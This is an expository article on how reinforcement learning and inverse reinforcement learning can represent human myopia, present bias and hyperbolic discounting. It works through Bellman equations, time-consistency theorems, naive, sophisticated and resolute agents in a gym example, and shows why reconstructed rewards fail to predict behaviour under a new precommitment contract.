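# Modelling Subrational Human Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning: Why Reward Design Alone Cannot Capture Myopia and Hyperbolic Discounting

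## How reinforcement learning represents a person who chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers also use its mathematics to describe people. A robot that works beside a person needs a model of what the person will do next, and an economist who simulates households needs a model of how they save. In the usual model, a person has a reward function, knows how the world works, gives rewards less weight by a constant factor for each step of delay, and acts to maximise the weighted total.

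Real people procrastinate, look only a little way ahead and misjudge what their actions will do. One possible way to model this behaviour is to change only the reward. For example, if someone keeps putting off a report, a modeller could reward the simulated person for putting it off.

### The Markov decision process

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards R(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These transition probabilities, or dynamics, depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The agent's goal is a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

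For example, a student can study or watch a film on the evening before an exam. Watching the film gives an immediate reward of 2, and studying gives 0. The student passes with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.5 after watching the film. Passing gives a reward of 10 one step later, and failing gives 0.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent expects from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. Here Q(study) = 0 + γ × 0.9 × 10 = 9γ, and Q(film) = 2 + γ × 0.5 × 10 = 2 + 5γ. With γ = 0.9 these come to 8.1 and 6.5, so the student should study. If γ is below 0.5, the film has the higher Q-value.

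Longer problems yield to the same arithmetic through the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state under the best policy:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The bracket is the Q-value of a under that policy. The agent only needs to look one step ahead, because V(s′) already accounts for all later rewards. When γ is below 1 and the MDP is finite, the equation has exactly one solution, which a computer can find by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, does something similar from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate of a Q-value towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

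All of this depends on exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, where d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps away. One step later, the weight on every remaining reward has grown by the same factor, 1/γ, so the agent still prefers the plan it made earlier.

### Running the model backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, though econometricians were already doing much the same thing and calling it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

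Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produced that behaviour. This assumption is called the planner, a rule that maps a reward function to a policy and includes the person's beliefs, discounting and depth of search. IRL starts from the observed policy and searches for a reward function that the planner would map to it. Rawat and Rust report that researchers often take the discount factor as known, and that they also commonly assume the person's beliefs equal the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. These assumptions leave only the reward to fit.

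Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward from a person's behaviour. One is to help a machine imitate the person, and it then matters little whether the inferred reward is the person's real one, as long as it helps the machine copy them. The other is to learn what the person prefers, which depends entirely on finding the real reward. A wrong model of how the person plans may therefore do little harm to imitation but ruin an attempt to learn preferences.

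A planner that always picks the best action is too brittle for real data, since a single slip would contradict it. Most IRL therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

P(a|s) = exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s,b)), summing over all actions b

The coefficient α sets how reliably the person picks the better action. (Many papers call it β, which economists use for present bias.) At α = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as α grows the person approaches perfect optimisation. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the student studies with probability 0.83 and watches the film on about one such evening in six. Doubling the reward for passing reduces the film's share to about one in 180. The rule is attractive because it makes larger mistakes rarer than smaller ones.

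The formula is more settled than the interpretation of its randomness. Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards, treats the randomness as error in optimising. In the econometric version, the person makes no error but responds to temporary influences on the reward that the observer cannot see. The two versions compute Q-values slightly differently, then apply the same exponential rule.

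### Noise is not bias

Under the Boltzmann rule, the action with the highest Q-value is always the most likely one. No setting of α therefore makes the student watch the film on nine evenings out of ten if the film is worth 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the beliefs are correct. With α fixed at 1 and the value of passing at 10, an IRL program can fit that behaviour only by raising its estimate of the film's value to about 5.8.

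That may be true. It may also be an artefact, because several quite different students would watch the film:

| Student | Q(study) | Q(film) | Better-looking action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film worth 2, γ = 0.9, correct beliefs | 8.1 | 6.5 | Study |
| Likes films more: film worth 4 | 8.1 | 8.5 | Film |
| Myopic: γ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | Film |
| Thinks studying gives only a 0.6 chance of passing | 5.4 | 6.5 | Film |

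The film lover is behaving sensibly. The student with the wrong odds is subrational, meaning that the student's behaviour departs systematically, and not just through random noise, from the policy that would maximise the student's own reward. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely, for human behaviour that deviates from perfect rationality, and includes risk aversion. The stricter sense is more useful here. A person who turns down money because the split is unfair may simply care about fairness, and a reward function can include that.

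The myopic student is harder to call biased. If 0.3 is the weight this student wants to give tomorrow, the film is the right choice. Choosing it shows a bias only when judged against some other standard, such as the weight the student would endorse on reflection. Myopia can also come from a short planning horizon, with full weight on the next n steps and none on anything later.

Hyperbolic discounting is different from myopia, though people often confuse them. The hyperbolic weight is d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls fast at first and slowly later. In an example that goes back to the economist Richard Thaler, a person chooses between one apple today and two apples tomorrow, and then between one apple in a year and two apples in a year and a day. A very impatient exponential discounter, with a daily γ below 0.5, takes the single apple both times, because the extra year multiplies the value of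 both options by γ³⁶⁵ and so doesn't change which is larger. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 2 per day also takes the one apple today, since two tomorrow are worth only 2/3 as much. A year out, the single apple is worth 1/731 and the pair 2/733, so this person prefers to wait for the pair. Once the year has passed, the same person will want the single apple, a preference reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

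Economists mostly use a simpler variant, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives rewards a weight of 1 now and βδᵗ at every later step t. A β below 1 gives the present extra weight and leaves discounting between later steps exponential. Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference* that a quasi-hyperbolic person switches to the sooner reward only once it is immediately available, while a hyperbolic person may switch some time before. Cheung also concludes that steady impatience predicts near-sighted choices in general, but not temptation or trouble with self-control.

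### How firm is the human evidence?

In a classic 1981 study, described in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Thaler asked people how large a later prize would have to be to be as attractive as $15 today. The median answers were $30 for three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years, which imply annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. An exponential discounter who wanted $30 after three months would have wanted $240 after a year and more than $61,000 after three.

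Machine-learning papers tend to take the next step for granted. Skalse and Abate, citing the standard review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), write that behavioural research suggests humans are better modelled as hyperbolic discounters. This model describes answers like those Thaler collected well, but the case that it describes what people want has become considerably weaker.

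The strongest evidence that a discount curve fitted to answers about money is not a direct measure of taste comes from *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024). It asked people to value sums such as $50 in twelve months, and also to value $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4 per cent and payable at once. The second task involves no waiting, and its correct answers follow an exponential curve. People's answers were hyperbolic anyway. Their implied annual impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each further year's worth of shrinking, compared with 5.6 points for each further year of real delay. In a separate experiment, choices that people made consistently and without doubting themselves showed only a tenth of the decline found in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors account for at least 90 per cent of the decline. Their experiments concern money and food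 vouchers, many of the choices were hypothetical, and people may well treat a cake in front of them differently.

Some present bias remains. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future and kept the gap between them fixed, people became somewhat more patient, and this effect did not grow with their confusion. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards they found 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), a substantial bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, found large differences between studies, mainly according to whether the reward was money.

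Showing that people reverse their preferences over time is harder than measuring the shape of their discount curve. Most experiments present near and distant choices in one session and assume that the person will feel the same way about "now" when the later date arrives. The direct test is to ask the same person again on that date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested for present bias and reversals separately and found that at least half of the subjects were time consistent. About half of the rest had shown no present bias in their choices at a single date, so something else had changed their minds.

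Hyperbolic discounting may not always be a mistake. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, consider an agent who might never collect a delayed reward and does not know how high that risk is. For any given level of risk, the agent should discount the reward exponentially. Averaging these exponential weights over a suitable distribution of risk levels gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the mean risk and t is the delay. The agent's hyperbolic discounting therefore comes from uncertainty about the dynamics rather than a special preference for the present.

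So a modeller can expect steep early discounting in people's answers and a real but uneven present bias, small for money and larger for food or effort. This evidence does not justify giving every simulated person a hyperbolic discount function, but it does not support the standard planner any better. The pattern may come from the discount function, from errors in valuing delayed sums or from uncertainty about getting paid, and none of these is part of the reward.

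### The claim

Coletta and colleagues briefly object to reward design in their literature review, where they discuss a technique in which a large language model (LLM) writes a reward function from a verbal description of the desired behaviour. Such a reward, they write, "cannot generate human behavior beyond what is reflected in the reward function". They give two reasons. Subrational behaviour can come from incorrect beliefs about the dynamics rather than from the reward, a point they take from 2018 work by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues. A reward of this kind also does not handle hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They offer no proof. Their own remedy is to train a policy directly on LLM-written demonstrations.

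The objection is plausible but too loosely worded to test, as the table of students shows. A reward of 4 for the film reproduces the behaviour of the student with the wrong odds, at least on that one evening. A more precise version of the objection fixes the dynamics at their true values, the discounting as exponential with a given γ, and the planner as optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so that only the reward varies. The question is then whether some reward makes this planner produce the biased person's policy in a single, unchanging MDP. Requiring the same reward to keep predicting the person after the dynamics change is a much stronger demand, and requiring it to rank outcomes as the person does is stronger still.

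## What non-exponential discounting does to a Markov decision process

The Bellman equation works only if, in the next state, the agent will weigh future rewards as it does now, up to a common factor. Without exponential discounting, the agent's present and future preferences no longer agree, so it becomes unclear what counts as the best policy.

### Why the ratio has to be constant

Take any discount function with d(0) = 1. Leaving out the immediate reward, the agent values the rest of its rewards today at

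d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + d(3)r₃ + … = d(1) × [ r₁ + (d(2)/d(1))r₂ + (d(3)/d(1))r₃ + … ]

One step later the agent counts delays afresh, and values the same rewards at

r₁ + d(1)r₂ + d(2)r₃ + …

The Bellman equation uses this last sum in place of the bracket. The two agree for every possible stream of rewards only if d(2)/d(1) = d(1), d(3)/d(1) = d(2), and so on. This means every further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, γ, so d(t) = γᵗ.

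Hyperbolic weights with k = 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is (1 + t)/(2 + t). Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that this ratio rises from 1/2 at t = 0 to 10/11 at t = 9. Today the agent values a unit of r₂ at 2/3 of a unit of r₁, but tomorrow it will value it at only half, although nothing in the world has changed.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the ratio between successive discount weights changes only once, from βδ for the first step to δ for every step after it. The ratio also changes when the planning horizon is cut short, because it is 1 up to the horizon and then drops to 0. A low γ keeps the ratio constant, so the Bellman equation still describes the myopic student with γ = 0.3.

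Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 discounts more steeply than γ = 0.8 over the first three steps of delay, equally on the fourth, and less steeply after that. Moghimi and colleagues give a grid example with six targets at different distances, some of them gambles. Switching from γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting makes a risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target, but makes two risk-averse agents choose more distant ones.

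*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) treats exponential discounting as the combination of two properties, time homogeneity and multiplicativity. Discounting is time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay, and multiplicative if the weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for the shorter delays that make it up. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative. If an agent instead attaches hyperbolic weights to fixed dates and never revises them, its discounting is multiplicative but not time-homogeneous.

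### The time-consistency theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan, without learning anything new, will continue to follow it. Strotz found that this happens only if the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate, that is, exponentially. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is still the same. With any other discount function, each date has its own optimal policy, which stops being optimal as time passes (*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, 2008).

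Strotz worked in continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to sequential decisions in discrete time with uncertain outcomes, and to agents whose discounting changes with age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward arriving at date t. The agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

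dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, so an agent who meets the condition never has a reason to switch.

For the other half, suppose the condition fails. Then there are two dates whose relative weight differs between two of the agent's ages. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later date, where r is halfway between the two relative weights. The agent then prefers the later reward at one age and the earlier one at the other.

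Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Suppose an agent can have either a reward of 7/12 one step from now or a reward of 1 two steps from now. The sooner reward is now worth 7/24 and the later one 8/24, so the agent plans to wait. One step later they are worth 7/12 and 6/12, so the agent takes the sooner reward. Its choice reverses because the later reward's weight, relative to the sooner one's, falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is below 7/12.

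If the agent uses the same function of delay at every age, the condition reduces to a constant ratio between successive weights, which is Strotz's result. At the extremes, an agent who cares only about the immediate reward is consistent, and so is one who doesn't discount at all.

The theorem covers all environments at once, so a non-exponential discounter will change plans in some of them but may behave consistently in the one a modeller studies. Small departures from consistency also do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans, judged by the agent's original preferences, is no larger than the total change in its weights from one step to the next. For an agent with γ = 0.9 that can plan only 50 steps ahead, with each reward between 0 and 1, their bound puts the loss below 0.06 out of a possible total of about 10.

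### Three agents at the gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a three-state MDP. At the start, the agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). After buying, it can exercise (reward −16) or go home (reward 0). If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later (reward 30). The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

From the start, buying and then exercising is worth

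−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and now going home is better. The cost of exercising is about 0.53 of its benefit, which lies between the relative weights of 1/2 and 2/3. The gym is therefore the proof's two-reward choice in everyday form.

With these rewards, no exponential discounter would buy a membership and then go home. If γ is above about 0.59, the agent buys and exercises, and if γ is lower, it never buys. Present bias leads to a broken plan only with certain rewards. With δ = 1 and the β of 0.75 that Cheung and colleagues estimated for non-monetary rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 0.75 × 30 = 6.5 at the gym door, so the agent exercises. The immediate penalty for exercising would have to be between 22.5 and about 28.7 for this agent to buy a membership and then skip the gym.

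What should the hyperbolic agent do? Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, each with its own Q-function.

A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start:

Q_R(s,t,a) = d(t)R(s,a) + the highest achievable expected value of d(t+1)r₁ + d(t+2)r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward after the action. (The published formula leaves out the factor d(t) on the immediate reward, but one of the paper's own examples comes out wrong without it.)

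A naive agent makes the best plan from its current state, takes the first action, and then plans again with time reset to zero. Its Q-function is Q_N(s,a) = Q_R(s,0,a).

A sophisticated agent also restarts its clock, but it knows that it will do so again:

Q_S(s,a) = R(s,a) + the expected value of d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + … under the policy it will actually follow

| | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
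|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: buy / go home | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| With a membership: exercise / go home | 2 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| What the agent does | Buys and exercises | Buys, then goes home | Goes home at once |

The sophisticated agent foresees that it would skip the gym, so a membership would cost it 1 and bring no benefit. Under exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality, so there is no need to choose between them in standard reinforcement learning.

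Skalse and Abate then put each Q-function into the Boltzmann rule to study how much an observer can infer about the reward from behaviour. With α = 1, the naive agent buys with probability 0.73 and, having bought, exercises with probability 0.27. The sophisticated agent buys with probability 0.27. It values a membership as though it were certain to skip, so it accounts for its change of preference but not for the randomness in its later choice. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three models fits people best.

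The distinction goes back to Strotz, who described spendthrifts who never notice that they keep breaking their plans, and two strategies for people who do notice. They can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, or they can precommit, which means restricting their later choices, often at some sacrifice. Strotz, for example, gave up interest by having his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine.

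Unlike a resolute agent, an agent that precommits needs something to hold it to its plan. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a penalty of 2 for any member who goes home without exercising. Going home with a membership is then worth −2, so the sophisticated agent will exercise, and at the start it will pay up to 1 for the contract. The naive agent expects to exercise anyway and will pay nothing. Paying to remove one's own options is therefore evidence of sophistication, which a discount rate alone could not explain.

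Foresight doesn't always make behaviour look more prudent. Hamaguchi and Tse (2024), in *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, compare the same three types as investors, calling the resolute one "pre-committing". In their model, which also makes investors risk-seeking over losses, the sophisticated investor takes more negatively skewed risks than the naive one. The term "time-consistent" can be confusing because Hamaguchi and Tse use it for the sophisticated agent's planning, whereas Moghimi and colleagues use it for the resolute agent, which keeps maximising its objective from time zero.

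Strotz concluded that someone who plans consistently would act like an exponential discounter, but this is not generally true in an MDP. Suppose a second gym doesn't let members leave without exercising. The sophisticated agent buys a membership there and exercises, but stays at home when the first gym is on offer. An agent who maximises these rewards under one fixed set of weights can't do both, unless staying at home and exercising tie exactly. If it prefers staying at home to exercising when members can skip, it still does when they can't. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of environments, joined by a coin toss, to prove that a sophisticated policy need not be optimal under any set of discount weights, exponential or otherwise.

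### Infinite sums, clocks and ties

Ordinary reinforcement learning often lets an MDP run forever, because exponential weights add up to a finite number. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total when γ = 0.9. Hyperbolic weights have no finite sum. With k = 1, the same reward is worth about 5.2 over a hundred steps and 14.4 over a million. A plan that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 2 both have infinite total value, so the agent can't rank them.

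The usual way of solving an MDP also loses its guarantee of convergence. Each pass through the Bellman equation normally multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most γ, which is below 1. Moghimi and colleagues note that the ratio between successive hyperbolic weights approaches 1, so this guarantee does not hold over an infinite horizon. Quasi-hyperbolic weights, unlike hyperbolic ones, have a finite sum of 1 + βδ/(1 − δ) when δ is below 1.

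Skalse and Abate avoid divergence by restricting the environment. Most of their results concern episodic MDPs, in which every policy reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter also allow endless environments, provided that the expected value of late rewards approaches zero. They also mention raising the hyperbolic weight to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite.

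In episodic MDPs, all three kinds of agent have at least one policy that fits their definition, whatever the discount function:

| Agent | Policy that always exists in an episodic MDP |
|---|---|
| Resolute | A deterministic one, though it may have to depend on time |
| Naive | A deterministic one that depends only on the state |
| Sophisticated | A deterministic one that depends only on the state |

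The proof for the sophisticated agent works backwards. In states where only one step remains, the agent picks the action with the highest reward. In states with at most two steps left, any later choice is already determined, so the agent can work out which action is best now. The same reasoning is repeated back to the start.

The resolute agent needs to track time because its best action in a state can depend on when it arrives. Skalse and Abate show this with a state that offers a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If the agent starts there, the options are worth 2 and 3/2, so it takes the 2. If it arrives two steps after the start, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. The naive and sophisticated agents take the 2 in both cases because they always measure delays from the current step.

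For sophisticated agents, the difficulty is that their definition may not determine what they do. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent starts at a crossroads. Turning right earns 1/2 immediately. Turning left leads to a second junction, where the agent can take 1 immediately or 2 one step later. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), those two options are worth the same at the second junction, so either choice is sophisticated. At the start, however, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. An agent that will take the 1 is therefore indifferent between left and right, while one that will wait for the 2 should turn left.

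"Always turn right and take the 1" and "always turn left and hold out for the 2" are therefore both sophisticated policies. An even mixture of them is not sophisticated, because turning left is then worth 7/12, more than the 1/2 for turning right, yet the agent still turns right half the time. The set of sophisticated policies is therefore non-convex, meaning that it lacks some mixtures of its own members. Under exponential discounting, any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal.

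Therefore, no table that assigns one number to each state and action can identify the sophisticated policies as exactly those that pick the highest number in each state. Skalse and Abate get a unique Q_S only by adding the rule that the agent splits its choices evenly between actions it finds equally good. At the crossroads, this rule gives turning left a value of 7/12. The rule is reasonable, but it is an assumption about how people break ties and does not follow from their preferences.

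In an episodic MDP, this kind of ambiguity needs an exact tie, which will be rare in practice, but without a fixed end it can arise with no ties. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent who can stop at any step and collect a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. A naive agent of this kind always sees a better reward one step ahead, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. A sophisticated agent has two possible policies, stopping at any odd-numbered step or stopping at any even-numbered one, which earn 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. Each policy is stable because an agent who waits at a stopping step knows that it will also wait at the next step, and the one after that is beyond its horizon.

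Economic models can have the same problem on a larger scale. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, report that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of possible outcomes when they added a form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting to the standard model of economic growth. Lattimore and Hutter see such ambiguity as a further reason to use time-consistent discounting. That is sound advice for designing an agent, but someone modelling a person can't choose that person's discount function.

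If episodes can go on indefinitely, a sophisticated agent may be unable to settle on one action. Skalse and Abate describe a state in which the agent can take a reward of 1 and very probably return two steps later, or set off towards a reward of 100 that is 29 steps away. Setting off is worth 3.3. If the agent will always take the small reward on later visits, taking it now is worth only 3.0, so setting off is better. But if it will set off on its next visit, taking the small reward first is worth about 4.1, so it does better to wait. The agent therefore can't stay sophisticated by always taking the same action in this state, but it can by randomising, or by counting its visits and setting off after a certain number.

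### Putting time into the state

Some of this damage is easy to repair. Let each state record the time as well as the situation, replace the reward R(s,a) with d(t)R(s,a), and apply no further discounting. In an episodic MDP the Bellman equation then works again:

V(s,t) = max over a of [ d(t)R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′,t+1) ]

A computer can solve the problem by starting at the last step and working back. A modeller whose software requires a fixed γ can use the reward d(t)R(s,a)/γᵗ, so that the software's discounting cancels out. Lattimore and Hutter credit Shane Legg and Hutter with the broader observation that explicit discounting is unnecessary because the environment can represent a preference for earlier rewards.

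The same repair can be made by varying the discount factor instead of the rewards, multiplying the value of the next state by d(t+1)/d(t) at time t. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such problems, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one action for each state and time.

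In the gym example, the time-stamped rewards are −1 for buying at time 0, −8 for exercising at time 1 and 10 for enjoying the benefits at time 2. At the gym door, exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2, so the agent goes in. A plain reward function can therefore represent this resolute agent, provided the modeller knows when the person made the plan. If the modeller is wrong by one step in either direction, the weights are wrong.

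The repair doesn't work for an agent whose clock restarts at every step. For the naive agent, let x be the time-stamped reward for exercising and y the one for enjoying the benefits, and keep the −1 for buying. The agent's plan at the start makes sense only if x + y is greater than 1, but its decision at the gym door makes sense only if x + y is less than 0, so no pair of rewards can explain both. A simulation can still produce the naive agent, but it has to solve a new problem at each step with the time set back to zero, carry out the first action and discard the rest of the plan. The sophisticated agent needs a different method, and Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a game with one player for each step, each with its own weights on the same rewards.

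Strotz distinguished between looking forward to a glass of champagne on 26 September because that day is one's birthday and giving it more weight because the day is getting close. The reward for that date can include the effect of the birthday, which matters equally whenever the person considers it, but not the effect of closeness, which depends on when they consider it.

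## What a reward function alone can reproduce, and where it fails

Coletta and colleagues objected that a designed reward can only generate behaviour that the reward already contains. In an environment that never changes, this hardly restricts a modeller, who can put almost any behaviour into a reward.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The crudest way to reproduce a person's behaviour with a reward function is to give the agent a reward of 0 for the action the person takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The agent can then earn the highest possible total, 0, only by doing what the person does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some reward function.

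A better construction also reproduces how often the person slips. Take any table of Q-values, however the person arrives at them, and define a new reward:

R′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max over b of Q(s′,b)

Moving the last term to the other side turns this into the Bellman equation, with R′ as the reward. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so an exponential maximiser with reward R′ computes exactly the table Q. If the maximiser and a person with these Q-values both always pick the highest-valued action, they behave identically. If both follow the Boltzmann rule, they also make the same mistakes equally often. The construction works whether the Q-values come from hyperbolic discounting, a short horizon or wrong beliefs.

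IRL researchers use the same inversion for people they assume to be rational. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) recovers the immediate reward by working backwards from the last states of an MDP. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward.

For the sophisticated agent at the gym, who foresees skipping the exercise and so never buys a membership, the construction gives these numbers with γ = 0.9:

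| Action | True reward | Agent's Q-value | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | −1 | −1 − 0.9 × 0 = −1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 | −1 − 0.9 × 30 = −28 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Go home (from either state) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exponential maximiser with these rewards ("the copy") values exercising at −28 + 27 = −1, so it would skip exercising. It therefore values a membership at −1 and stays at home. Under the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, it buys a membership with probability 0.27, as the original does.

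The method requires the modeller to know the dynamics and the person's choices to depend only on the state, so a resolute agent may need a clock in its state. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle for someone who only wants to simulate a customer of this gym.

### Log-policy rewards and potential shaping

A second construction doesn't even require the dynamics. It applies to an entropy-regularised agent, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices random as well as its ordinary reward. This agent follows the Boltzmann rule, but it values a state at V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over the actions, where an ordinary maximiser would use the highest Q-value. (The formula sets α to 1.)

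*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the person's policy, log π(a|s), can serve as the reward. If we assume that every state has value 0, the Q-value of an action equals its reward, log π(a|s). The value of a state is then the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0, as assumed. Under the Boltzmann rule, the agent chooses each action with probability π(a|s), so it reproduces the person's policy exactly.

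In the gym example, the sophisticated agent with α = 1 buys with probability 0.27 and, if it has bought, exercises with probability 0.27. The log-policy reward is therefore −1.31 for buying or exercising and −0.31 for going home. The reward for enjoying the benefits is 0, because an agent that has exercised has no other option. This reward no longer includes the 30 units that made exercise worthwhile, but it produces the same behaviour. Every future state is worth 0, so the discount factor has no effect, and a completely myopic agent with this reward would act the same way.

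Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive every other reward that gives an entropy-regularised agent the same policy. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces the policy π, with v as its value function. No other reward does.

The added terms are an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The modeller assigns each state a potential Φ, which is 0 at the end of the episode. Each step's reward then adds γΦ(s′) for the state the agent enters and subtracts Φ(s) for the state it leaves. The amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, because the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted by another factor of γ. Over a whole episode, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the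 same for every plan.

Suppose the modeller gives gym membership a potential of 10. The copy's reward for buying rises by 9, from −1 to 8. Its reward for exercising falls to −38, and its reward for going home from the gym falls to −10. The agent now seems to love buying memberships and hate being at the gym, but it still stays at home.

Potential-based shaping can't explain why R′ differs from the true reward. Both give the same reward for going home from either state and for enjoying the benefits. Each of these actions ends the episode, so a nonzero potential in the state where it is taken would have changed its reward. All three potentials must therefore be 0, which means shaping can't produce the extra penalty of 12 for exercising.

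At the gym door, the hyperbolic agent gives the benefit a weight of 0.5, while the copy gives it 0.9. To offset this difference in discounting, the construction adds 0.4 times the benefit to the penalty for exercising. Under R′, the penalty therefore grows with the benefit. It would be 24 for a benefit of 20, and is 28 for a benefit of 30.

### A contract that the copy won't sign

Modellers often want predictions for conditions that nobody has observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.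 A record of which cars people bought under the old tax could not have supported that conclusion. Cao and colleagues make the same point with Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, in which he argued that people change how they make decisions when the rules around them change.

Suppose that the gym now offers a binding contract for the same fee of 1. As at the second gym described earlier, members can't leave until they have exercised. The real agent signs, since buying and then exercising is worth 1 to it from the start. The copy values the contract at

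−1 − 0.9 × 28 + 0.81 × 30 = −1.9

and stays at home. With choices made by the Boltzmann rule, the real agent signs with probability 0.73 and the copy with probability 0.13. The log-policy reward does no better, at 0.10.

Choosing a different reward or discount factor doesn't help, for the same reason as with the second gym. The contract only removes the plan of buying and going home. If forced exercise gives the same rewards as voluntary exercise, an exponential maximiser that stayed at home before will sign only if exercising and staying at home have equal value.

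No exponential maximiser will pay just to restrict its future choices. The value of a state is the value of the best available plan, and removing plans can't increase a maximum. A restriction could still help an agent that expected to abandon the best plan later, but an exponential maximiser never expects to do so. It may accept a restriction in return for a lower price, or because the restriction changes how other people behave.

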